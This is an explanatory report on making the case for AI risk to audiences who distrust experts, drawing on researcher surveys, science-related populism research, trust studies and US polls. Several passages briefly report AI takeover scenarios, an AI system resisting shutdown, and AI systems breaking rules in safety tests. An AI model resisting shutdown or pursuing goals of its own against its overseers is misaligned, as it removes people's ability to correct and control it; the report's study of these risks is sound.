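# Making the case for AI risk to audiences who distrust expert authority

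## The expert warning about AI and the populist objection to it

Many of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI), or who did the research behind it, have publicly warned that it could do enormous harm, including causing human extinction. Campaigners, journalists and politicians who repeat these warnings usually cite an authority, such as a Nobel laureate, a company's chief scientist or a poll of several thousand researchers. "AI risk" means the whole range of harms from AI, including job loss, misuse and loss of human control. "Catastrophic risk" means the part of AI risk that involves mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Few people can check claims about catastrophic risk themselves, so the public case for it depends heavily on who is making the claims, but some listeners see those people's credentials as a reason for suspicion.

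### The argument from expert authority

The usual argument is that the people who know AI best think it could be catastrophic, so everyone else should believe them, the public should worry, and governments should act. Speakers often don't say outright that people should defer to experts, which is the step a distrustful listener rejects.

The best-known example dates from May 2023, when hundreds of researchers, executives and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence places "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war as "a global priority". The statement doesn't explain how extinction would happen, so its persuasive force depends on who signed it. The center, a nonprofit, intended this, because it wanted to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures took the worst risks seriously.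 According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the organisers confirmed every signature by email or personal contact.

Policy writers build on such material. One passage of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that all the relevant companies and governments need to coordinate, and all its evidence is reports of what eminent or well-placed people believe. It cites the 2023 statement, a 20% estimate of catastrophe from Yoshua Bengio, whom it introduces as a Turing Award winner and the most cited living scientist, and a 10–25% estimate from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic.

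*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question was about the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers to that question and found a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. A campaigner can therefore truthfully report that at least half of these researchers gave 5% or more, and a sceptic that they disagree widely about the size of the risk.

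Some researchers object to the survey's questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 people invited to take part, but he declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that asking them promotes the idea that the threat is real. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided this problem by asking an open question. In June and July 2024, they asked 4,260 AI researchers worldwide to name the one thing that most worried them. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% wrote about alignment and control, meaning whether AI will act on human values and stay under human direction. Malicious use (11%), misuse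 (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) were each named more often.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still be very worried about misinformation. The open answers also date from mid-2024, when AI was far less capable than it is now, and opinion in the field seems to have moved since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. Still, experts agree only on the weak claim that the danger is worth taking seriously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which is sympathetic to the warning, starts from the fact that prominent researchers disagree dramatically about how large the danger is.

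Someone who asks a chatbot instead of the experts will probably still hear the experts' views. Kauk put the same extinction question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the human answers. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk warns that AI systems may thus convey a consensus that does not exist among people.

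The warnings of November 2026 were much starker than the 2023 statement. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, hosted three evenings of lectures in Toronto and gave the stage to Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton told the audience that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Christiano began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) records his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and "call the shots", and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop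 the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed, and added that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident".

Within days, Constantin (2026) reported another figure in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, and Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, summarised Christiano's view as a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. These figures are compatible, because a system that could take over might not do so, and because a coin flip over three years leaves most of the risk for the later years. But a listener who does not already trust Christiano has little help in reconciling a coin flip, a tenth and a third, and no way to check any of them. Christiano also offered evidence,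 including the behaviour of an AI agent during a safety test, but the headlines mostly emphasised his standing, with phrases such as "OpenAI board member", "Expert warns" and "a top AI researcher said".

Insider warnings, which come from people who build AI or profit from it, have become common. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns, an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Christiano and other well-known figures then backed that warning (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic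 researcher's human extinction warning*). Insiders know things that outsiders don't, but they also have salaries, shares and reputations tied to the technology, and a listener may give more weight to either fact.

### What a non-expert can see

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI risks into 24 types, which 272 experts from many countries rated in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymously, read one another's reasons and then rate again. It separates familiar harms, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud, from emerging ones, such as AI systems pursuing unintended goals. The table below shows, for six groups of harms, what a person without training can observe and what depends on specialists.

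| Harm | What a non-expert can see | What rests on expert inference |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and false information | A scam call, a forged video, a relative who believed it | How much of it there is, and who runs it |
| Privacy and discrimination | An unexplained rejection by a lender or employer | Whether the software treats groups differently, which takes data on many applicants |
| Job loss | A layoff, a driverless truck on a familiar road | How many jobs will go, and how many of the losses AI caused |
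| Concentration of power | Who owns the companies and how much they spend | Whether their lead could become permanent |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | The damage, once an attack succeeds | Whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen |
| Loss of human control | Published accounts of AI systems breaking rules in tests | Whether future systems would deceive their overseers, and whether a takeover would follow |

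Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, described a visible AI risk in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press report on a poll of US adults. He pictured "a train of self-driving trucks" running up and down the interstate around the clock, with his own job gone. He didn't need an expert's forecast to imagine this, but an ordinary working life contains nothing to compare with the claim that AI systems will one day resist being switched off.

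Roughly, then, the worse the harm, the more the case for it depends on experts, and their numbers for the worst harms are opinions too. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if present practices continue, and a financial loss above $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues caution that such values summarise "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said in Toronto that an AI system resisting a shutdown could create confusion about what was happening, so that "a person on the street" could not tell whether AI, the government or the tech companies were to blame. If he is right, even such an event might not settle the matter for people without inside knowledge.

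### Populism, science-related populism and anti-intellectualism

The British politician Michael Gove said in 2016 that people in his country "have had enough of experts". Mede and Schäfer (2020) use the remark in *Science-related populism* to show that populists target scholars as well as politicians. They follow the definition now most common among political scientists, which treats populism as a set of ideas that describes society as a moral conflict between a virtuous people and a corrupt elite over who should make political decisions. These ideas are "thin" because they specify who should rule but not what the rulers should do, so populism combines with other ideologies and appears on both the left and the right. It therefore includes no position on AI by itself.

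"Populism" is a contested concept, and critics also use the word as an insult. Webber (2023), in *Understanding Populism*, suspects that some attacks on populism express discomfort with democracy. He finds that all populist movements claim to speak for the people as a whole, although in practice they take sides in disagreements among citizens and attribute their side to everyone. By that standard, doubting an AI company's forecast does not make someone a populist. Not every critic of science is a populist either. Mede and Schäfer exclude from populism ethical worries about biotechnology, religious objections, and research that corporations commission to obscure the evidence.

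Science-related populism is populism that targets scientists, and it has four components. The first is *the ordinary people*, whose common sense and daily experience populists treat as real knowledge. The second is *the academic elite*, a supposedly immoral and self-serving group that ignores the people's needs. The other two are powers that populists believe belong to the people but are wrongly held by the elite. *Decision-making sovereignty* is the power to decide what gets researched, by whom and with what money, and *truth-speaking sovereignty* is the power to say what is true.

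The expert warning about AI fits this picture uncomfortably well. Mede and Schäfer describe the ideal world of science-related populism as one where scientists don't disturb people's orderly lives with unnatural innovations or apocalyptic scenarios. With AI, the same profession produces both. Big business is another standard populist target, and many leading AI researchers work for or advise large companies. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The page for the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* lists an insurance company as presenting partner and a telecommunications company as evening sponsor. None of this affects whether the warning is true, but a listener who expects elites to work together will notice it.

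The two sovereignty claims, however, have different implications for warnings about AI. A statement such as "the risk is 10%" relies purely on truth-speaking authority, so a science-related populist has every reason to resent it. But if ordinary people decided what scientists may research, as these populists demand, they could use that power to stop the building of superintelligence.

Researchers who measure these attitudes require all four components to be present. *Who supports science-related populism?* (Mede, Schäfer and colleagues, 2022) uses a 2019 telephone survey of 1,050 people in Switzerland, with two statements for each component. One statement was "scientists are only after their own advantage"; another was that the people should have influence on scientists' work. The scoring method, named after the political scientist Gary Goertz, gives each person the lowest of their four component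 scores instead of the average. On a scale from 1 to 5, someone who scores 5 on three components and 1 on the demand to influence research would average 4, which looks like strong populism, but their Goertz score would be 1.

That person would be an example of anti-intellectualism, a general distrust of experts and intellectuals that can exist without populism. An anti-intellectual thinks professors are out of touch or no wiser than anyone else, but may be content to leave them alone. The two attitudes often occur together, and how common each is depends on the country and the wording of the survey question. The difference matters to someone making a case about AI because an anti-intellectual may simply ignore the credentials, whereas a science-related populist sees them as a claim to power that belongs to someone else.

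Rejecting an authority, rejecting its evidence and rejecting its conclusion are also different things. Mede and Schäfer draw on studies of each pattern. In debates about immigration, writers and readers of two right-wing Finnish websites broadly accepted the scientific method as the way to find the truth, but they thought a corrupt research community was applying it badly and turned to their own alternative authorities. Researchers who studied conspiracy theorists described them as "pro-science". On a Canadian radio talk show, by contrast, the objection was to the scientific method itself, and first-hand experience was valued above academic studies as a source of knowledge.

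A listener of the Finnish kind might dismiss a list of signatories but still examine a leaked document or a published test result, particularly if a trusted outsider presented it. The Canadian kind would probably care for neither, but could arrive at the same policy from experience. Stephanie Stewart, a junior-high teacher in Utah, complained to Ortutay and Sanders that the government was letting AI companies "do whatever they want". She cited no expert, but her conclusion is close to one that many experts hold. In the same US poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This does not show that people accept a forecast of extinction, but it does show that support for control reaches well beyond those who would defer to a scientist. Distrusting a messenger is not a reason to believe the opposite of the message. Whether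 non-experts ought to defer to experts is a separate question.

### Three ways of testing a message

Researchers and campaign pollsters mostly use three methods to find out which arguments persuade people. Each measures something narrower than its users sometimes assume.

A survey experiment randomly assigns people to see different messages, or none, and then asks them all the same questions. The groups should be alike in every other respect, so any difference beyond sampling error is due to the message. Suppose 1,000 people read a warning and 1,000 do not, and 46% of the readers say they are worried about AI, against 40% of the others. The effect is 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 either way. If only a quarter of the sample distrusts experts, each group has 250 such people, the margin grows to about 9 points, and the same 6-point difference could easily be noise. Many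 experiments are too small to estimate effects precisely among people who distrust experts. The choice of comparison can also make results hard to interpret. If one group reads "scientists warn that AI could escape human control" and the other reads nothing, the experiment can't separate the effect of citing scientists from the effect of raising the subject. And an answer given minutes after reading does not show that the effect lasts, that it survives an opponent's reply, or that anyone will act on it.

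In a MaxDiff ("maximum difference") test, people see a few messages at a time, often four, and pick the most and least compelling. They repeat this with new combinations until every message has appeared with many of the others. Two picks from a set of four settle five of the six possible pairings, so the method yields a lot of information for little effort. It also prevents people from rating everything "very convincing". Analysts then give each message a weight so that its chance of being picked as best equals its weight divided by the total weight of the set. A message with a weight of 3, shown with three messages that each have a weight of 1, should be picked as best half the time. The ranking is relative, so the winner of a weak list may persuade nobody, and a message's share can fall merely because someone added a better one. MaxDiff also measures which messages people judge compelling,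 not whether their own opinions change, since a person who already agrees with a slogan may well pick it as the best.

In a dial test, a small audience watches a speech or advertisement, in a room or online, and each person turns a dial to show approval from moment to moment, typically from 0 to 100 with 50 as neutral. Software averages the readings every second and draws a line over the video, often with separate lines for Republicans and Democrats in the United States. This shows which phrase lost the audience, which a question at the end would miss. But there is usually no comparison group, and a few dozen recruits cannot represent a country. An average of 50 may mean indifference, or that half the room is at 90 and half at 10. The dial also does not distinguish between reactions. It can rise because the speaker flatters the audience, and it can drop at the mention of human extinction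 because the thought is unpleasant, even among people who have just begun to believe the risk is real.

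## Who distrusts experts, and how AI scientists and companies are seen

Few people are science-related populists in the full sense, but many share one or two of the beliefs. Researchers measure the attitude with the eight statements of the SciPop scale. The table paraphrases these statements, which *The Effect of Science-Related Populism on Vaccination Attitudes and Decisions*, a study of 870 people in Germany and Austria, lists in full. It also gives the average agreement that Mede and colleagues found in Switzerland, from 1 (full disagreement) to 5 (full agreement).

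| Component | The two statements | Swiss average |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary people | They are good and honest; trust in their own common sense unites them | 3.29 |
| The academic elite | Scientists look after their own advantage; they are "in cahoots with politics and business" | 2.77 |
| Decision-making sovereignty | The people should influence scientists' work; "people like me" should help choose research topics | 2.87 |
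| Truth-speaking sovereignty | In doubt, the life experience of ordinary people beats scientists' estimates; common sense deserves more weight and studies less | 3.16 |

Swiss respondents were more willing to praise ordinary people than to accuse scientists. The Goertz method takes each person's lowest component score as their overall score. By this method, 2.8% scored 4 or higher and 55.1% scored 2 or lower.

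Far more people agree with single statements critical of experts. Mede and colleagues cite surveys in which 44% of Americans said experts deserve less trust than ordinary people, and 77% of Germans said they need people with practical experience, rather than experts without it, to solve their problems. The size of the distrustful audience therefore depends on whether it includes everyone with a single grievance or only those who hold the whole set of beliefs. For warnings about AI, the larger group probably matters more, since one doubt about a scientist's motives is enough to undermine an appeal to credentials.

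In Switzerland, people with a secondary education scored higher than both university graduates and people who had finished only compulsory school. High scorers tended to know few scientists and to do worse on a short test of scientific knowledge. They were more interested in science than other people, although this result weakened when the researchers averaged all eight answers instead of using the Goertz method. Left-leaning people scored slightly lower than moderates, and right-leaning people did not differ clearly from moderates.

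The overall score did not differ by age or place of residence, but its components did. Older people were more likely to put common sense above scientific studies, and younger people were more likely to want a say in research, so the two tendencies cancelled out. People in smaller municipalities thought more highly of ordinary people but were not clearly more hostile to scientists. An appeal to common sense might therefore attract an older audience than an offer of public control over AI research, and a rural audience that trusts its own judgement does not necessarily dislike researchers.

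### Whether populists trust scientists less

Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, gave the SciPop scale to 71,922 people, nearly all online, between November 2022 and August 2023. The survey also included 12 questions about trust in scientists, covering their competence, integrity, benevolence (whether they care about people's well-being) and openness to other views. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall.

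The average combines high ratings for scientists' competence with lower ratings for their honesty, concern for others and openness. Across the 68 countries, 78% of respondents thought scientists qualified to do important research, but only 57% thought most scientists honest, 56% thought them concerned about people's well-being, and 42% thought they paid attention to others' views. A warning signed by famous prizewinners mainly addresses doubts about competence, which few people have.

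Men, younger people, rural residents and people on low incomes trusted scientists slightly less, but these differences were very small, as was the effect of a university education. In most countries, Cologna and colleagues found no credible link between political orientation and trust. In the United States, conservatives trusted scientists less than liberals did, while in some Eastern European, Southeast Asian and African countries, right-leaning people trusted them more. They suggest that the attitudes of political leaders may explain such patterns better than ideology does. If they are right, a party's supporters could change their minds about AI scientists fairly quickly once its leaders took a side.

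People with stronger science-related populist attitudes trusted scientists less. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* (Mede, Cologna and colleagues, 2025), which describes the same data, links these attitudes in particular to a lower opinion of scientists' integrity.

Yang and Ma (2026), in *The Fragility of Global Comparisons of Perceived Scientist Trustworthiness*, reanalysed the data and challenged this result on the grounds of measurement invariance, the requirement that a set of questions work the same way in every group compared. If people in two countries trust scientists equally, but people in one of them avoid the ends of any scale, the countries' averages will differ for a reason unrelated to trust. Cologna and colleagues acknowledged that their questions passed only the weakest test of invariance but averaged the answers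 anyway, which is common in surveys across many languages.

Yang and Ma instead used a method called alignment, which estimates how differently each country uses the questions and corrects for it. The correction worked only for competence and openness, so they built a new trust score from those two and left out integrity and benevolence. On that score, 62 of the 68 countries changed rank. Uruguay fell 15 places and the Democratic Republic of Congo rose 12. The link between populism and trust was also no longer statistically significant (coefficient 0.003, p = 0.775).

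The disagreement probably arises because the two trust scores measure different things. Populists accuse scientists of serving themselves and colluding with the powerful, which is an attack on their integrity and benevolence. Someone who thinks scientists are competent but corrupt would look distrustful on the original score and much less so on the new one. A differently titled version of the reanalysis, *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026), uses benevolence and openness instead. In that version, the coefficients for education and income barely differ between the aligned scores and plain averages of the same questions, so alignment changed little for at least those two factors. Yang and Ma also weighted respondents differently, and they attribute some of the change to that.

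The coefficient of 0.003 means that populists rate scientists about the same as other people with similar attitudes to science do. Populists as a group may still trust scientists less, because both teams tested populism in models that already included people's belief that science benefits them, their willingness to rely on scientists' advice and their trust in the scientific method. Someone who prefers common sense to studies will tend to score low on these, so controlling for these attitudes removes much of what makes a populist different. In Yang and Ma's results, for example, people high in social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between social groups, rated scientists clearly lower until the model included those three attitudes, and then the gap vanished.

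Evidence from a single country avoids the problem of comparing nations. In the United States, *To Fund or Not to Fund?* (2025) examined trust in federal science agencies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Science Foundation. Both conservatism and science-related populism predicted lower trust and less support for research funding, and populism was the stronger predictor. Populists probably trust scientists less, mainly because they doubt scientists' motives, but the 68-country data can't show how much less and shouldn't be used to rank countries.

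Trust also varies between fields of research. *A four-level model of political polarization over science* compares trust in six fields across ten European countries. People's general trust in science was by far the best predictor of their trust in any one field. Among people with similar general trust, those on the right trusted environmental science and sociology somewhat less than others did, and agricultural science and economics somewhat more. Voting for a populist party had almost no separate effect. AI research doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because like agricultural science it serves industry, and like environmental science it produces warnings about what industry is doing.

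### How Americans rate AI scientists

Between 2023 and 2025, Walter, Ophir and colleagues asked national samples of US adults about climate scientists, AI scientists and scientists in general (*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, 2025). The study, which involved the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, used 13 statements about scientists' credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes and benefit to society. The table shows some results on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is more favourable. The climate figures are from November 2023 and the others from February 2025.

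| | Climate scientists | Scientists in general | AI scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.83 | 3.91 | 3.65 |
| Trustworthy | 3.62 | 3.56 | 2.97 |
| Share my values | 3.31 | 3.19 | 2.67 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.99 | 2.85 | 2.33 |
| Benefit people like me | 3.29 | 3.88 | 3.34 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, all statements | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

AI scientists scored lowest overall. They were only slightly behind on competence but far behind on trustworthiness and shared values, and they scored worst on unintended consequences. Americans mostly accept that AI scientists are good at their work but doubt that the work will turn out as intended, which is close to what the scientists who issue the warnings say themselves. Stressing how accomplished they are will therefore probably add little.

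Conservatives rated AI scientists lower than liberals did, but the gap was about a third of the gap for scientists in general and about a fifth of the gap for climate scientists. Ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in views of climate scientists and only 2% of the variation in views of AI scientists in 2025. Fox News viewers tended to have lower opinions of climate scientists and of scientists in general, but by 2025 watching Fox News had no clear link with opinions of AI scientists.

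Ratings of AI scientists are less polarised than ratings of scientists in general mostly because liberals rate AI scientists lower, so the lower polarisation doesn't help someone who wants to cite them. AI scientists scored lower overall and the gap between liberals and conservatives was 0.57 smaller, so liberals' ratings must have fallen further than conservatives'. Liberals usually give scientists the benefit of the doubt, but they were much less willing to give it to AI scientists. The audience that distrusts AI experts is therefore wider than the conservative audience that distrusts climate experts.

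The statements don't distinguish researchers who warn about AI from those who build it, so it is unclear whether a well-known critic of the industry would be rated as low as one of its engineers. The ratings hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, although many more people were using AI. Walter and colleagues conclude that the distrust is more than a passing panic over a new technology.

### Distrust of the companies and worry about the technology

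Company leaders have a worse reputation than scientists. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports a survey of US adults released on September 30, after a series of public warnings about AI agents escaping human control. Only 3% of respondents had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% did not have much, and 45% had none.

Most of the same respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Some 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected the opposite, about the same as in March.

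Distrust and worry overlap a great deal in these answers. If 73% were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders, then at least 47% must have been in both groups (73 + 74 − 100). So nearly two-thirds of the concerned, and perhaps many more, distrusted the company leaders. Their worry is unlikely to have come from faith in the executives who sign warnings. The overlap does not show that distrust causes worry, because both could come from a general pessimism about technology or big business.

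People can also express this concern without believing that AI will probably kill people. The question asked whether AI could "potentially" threaten survival, and nearly half of the concerned chose the milder answer. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between two threats, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% gave no opinion. A warning about loss of control therefore addresses the greater worry of a minority, though a large one.

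Support for rules was much broader than concern about any particular danger. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% said it was very important that the United States establish guardrails for AI, and 17% said somewhat important. Making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development, had 86% support and 9% opposition. Since only 24% had any real trust in the leaders, most supporters of independent standards must have lacked that trust. The standards' independence is presumably part of their appeal, because people would not have to rely on the companies' word. They would still have to trust whoever sets the standards, who would probably be experts of some kind.

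When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of AI development, 47% preferred to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a poll published in the same month, also reports that Americans want to slow AI development rather than stop it. The AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported in October worded the question differently, and 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

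### Party differences in 2026

Walter and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet been politicised in the United States. In a 2026 University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, more than 84% of Republicans, Democrats and independents alike saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society. Of all respondents, 69.5% expected harmful unintended outcomes, a fear that also lowered ratings of AI scientists. Other questions divide the parties more. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results by party from a June and July survey of 1,320 US adults, and YouGov asked about the pace of AI in July.

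| Share of each group who | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | 68% | 65% | 56% |
| Say government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| Expect AI to harm jobs over ten years (Annenberg) | 66% | 57% | 50% |
| Expect AI to harm privacy over ten years (Annenberg) | 74% | 68% | 65% |
| Expect AI's overall effect on the US to be negative (Annenberg) | 41% | 46% | 36% |
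| Oppose new data centres in their area (Annenberg) | 69% | 53% | 54% |

Republicans were less worried than Democrats in every row, but at least half of them shared each concern except the one about AI's overall effect. Republican opposition to new data centres in their area had risen from 39% to 54% in four months. People can see data centres for themselves, and such a fast rise would be hard to attribute to deference to experts.

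Views of AI itself have begun to follow party lines, in the opposite direction from trust in scientists. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, though the overall figure barely moved. Fox News found in April that 53% of Republican voters had a favourable view of AI, as did 57% of Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement. In contrast, 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents had an unfavourable view.

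This complicates the idea that distrust of experts leads to worry about AI. Conservatives, who on average trust scientists least, are now somewhat friendlier to AI than liberals are. However, party is a rough stand-in for distrust of experts, since conservatives and people who distrust experts overlap only partly. Annenberg's figures by age also don't match the usual picture of the person who resents science. Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic, with 47% expecting a negative effect on the country, against 30% of those aged 65 or over. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% were pessimistic, compared with 29% of heavy users. Fox's most pessimistic groups included women without a college degree, whereas men trusted scientists slightly less in the 68-country survey.

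### Why AI differs from climate change

Campaigners often use climate change as the model for how a divided public responds to expert warnings. People who distrust climate scientists also tend to doubt the danger. Climate scientists describe harm from other people's products, such as oil and cars, so a person who thinks the scientists are biased has a ready reason to think the harm is exaggerated. In Walter and colleagues' data, opinions of climate scientists and ideology together accounted for 61% of the variation in support for funding climate research. For AI research in 2025, opinions of AI scientists and ideology together accounted for 20%, and ideology by itself had no clear effect.

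Distrust of AI experts can as easily increase worry about AI as reduce it, because the same profession builds the technology and warns about it. Someone who thinks AI scientists are careless or AI executives are greedy has a reason to expect bad results without trusting anyone's forecast. The Quinnipiac figures fit this, as does the finding that unintended consequences, not incompetence, hurt AI scientists' reputation most.

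This advantage has limits. Suspicion of an AI company gives people reason to worry about how it will use its power, about lost jobs and about stolen data. It gives them less reason to think that an AI system might act against the company's wishes, which is the central claim in warnings of catastrophe. A suspicious listener may even take that claim as a boast about how powerful the product is. Republicans have become friendlier to AI since 2024, which suggests that the public could still divide along party lines, as it did over climate change, if politicians give their supporters a reason to.

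## What happens when distrustful people are told that experts agree

Climate campaigners have long tried to win over a divided public by repeating that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. This is a consensus message, which offers expert agreement as its only evidence. It is an obvious model for people who want the public to take AI risk seriously, but researchers disagree about how it affects people who distrust experts. One American study found that it pushed the most distrustful further away, while a much larger international study found that people with low trust corrected their beliefs about the consensus more than others did.

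### The gateway belief model

Most research on consensus messages relies on the gateway belief model, which the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues set out in 2015. It starts from the observation that many people underestimate how far scientists agree. According to the model, a consensus message raises their estimate, the "gateway" belief, which makes them more likely to believe the scientific claim and to worry about it. Belief and worry then make them more willing to support public action.

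When a message tells people that experts agree, its effect shrinks at each step from their estimate of the agreement to their worry to their support for action. Suppose the message raises the estimate by 12 percentage points, each of those points adds 0.02 to worry on a seven-point scale, and each extra point of worry adds 0.3 to support. The message then adds 0.24 to worry but only about 0.07 to support (12 × 0.02 × 0.3). These figures are invented, but real experiments show similar shrinkage. The evidence is also weaker for the later steps. Researchers can randomly assign who sees the message, which shows that it changed the estimate. They can't randomly assign whose estimate goes up, so the evidence for the later steps depends on correlations between people who may differ in other ways.

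The model gives some reason to hope that these messages work even on a hostile audience. Conceding that scientists agree is easier than conceding that they are right, so sceptics can revise their estimate of the agreement without accepting the scientists' conclusions. The legal scholar Dan Kahan argued instead that people judge evidence, including evidence about what experts think, by whether it suits their group's values, so he predicted that consensus messages would widen divisions.

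The process can also run in reverse. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* describes research in which messages casting doubt on scientists' agreement lowered people's estimates of that agreement, their worry and their support for action. The Republican consultant Frank Luntz had the same idea in 2002, when he advised his party to keep the lack of scientific certainty at the centre of the climate debate.

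### More opposition among the most distrustful Americans

Merkley (2020), in *Anti-Intellectualism, Populism, and Motivated Resistance to Expert Consensus*, measured general distrust of experts using answers to questions about how far people trusted groups such as doctors, economists and financial experts. The data came from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and a new survey of 3,614 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. In both surveys, people who distrusted experts more tended to reject the expert position on climate change, nuclear power, genetically modified food and water fluoridation. The link was particularly strong among people interested in politics. Ideology and party predicted these views less consistently.

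Merkley then ran an experiment on the Mechanical Turk sample. A random group read what experts agree on about the four topics, then everyone rated their support for each expert position. Merkley reports in Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, that among people with little anti-intellectual sentiment, those who had read about the consensus were 6 points more supportive than those who hadn't. Among strong anti-intellectuals, those who had read about it were 9 points less supportive.

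The experiment also randomly varied what people read beforehand. Some read an ordinary, nonpolitical news story, and others read a lightly edited report of a Donald Trump rally that included a populist quotation. Some versions attributed the quotation to a politician the reader was likely to favour (Trump for Republicans, Bernie Sanders for Democrats and independents), and others to Angus King, an independent senator. The rhetoric had an effect even when it did not mention experts. Anti-intellectualism predicted resistance to the consensus information twice as strongly among people who had read the rhetoric as among those who had not.

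Hostile talk about elites seems to remind people of their distrust of experts. A speaker who attacks AI companies as a corrupt elite and then cites eminent scientists may therefore make those citations less persuasive.

The 9-point reversal deserves some caution. Merkley estimates that 20% to 25% of Americans distrust experts. If the sample was similar, and the two random assignments split it evenly into four groups of about 900, each group had only around 200 such people. Mechanical Turk workers are also not representative of the country. Merkley's 2019 doctoral dissertation, *When experts talk, does anyone listen?*, uses a survey of the same size and states its conclusion more mildly, describing anti-intellectuals as "less persuaded" by messages of expert agreement. The difference matters to campaigners because a message that increases opposition is worse than one that only wastes effort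 by failing to persuade.

### Canadians and face masks

Distrust can also matter when experts give practical advice. Merkley and Loewen (2021) surveyed 27,615 Canadians in 11 rounds between March and July 2020 for *Anti-intellectualism and the mass public's response to the COVID-19 pandemic*. They scored each person's distrust of doctors, scientists, economists, professors, experts in general and the national public health agency from 0 to 1. The average was 0.36, and a tenth of the sample scored above 0.59.

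Face masks provided a natural test because the advice changed. Canadian officials first cautioned the general public against wearing them, then acknowledged on April 6 that masks could help, and officially recommended them on May 20. In early April, mask wearing was not clearly related to distrust of experts. Among the most trusting people, the share who had worn a mask in the past week then rose from 21% to 81% by early July. Among people more distrustful than 95% of Canadians (0.65 on the scale), it reached only 46%, and among the most distrustful it did not rise at all. Mask wearing did not diverge in this way by political ideology.

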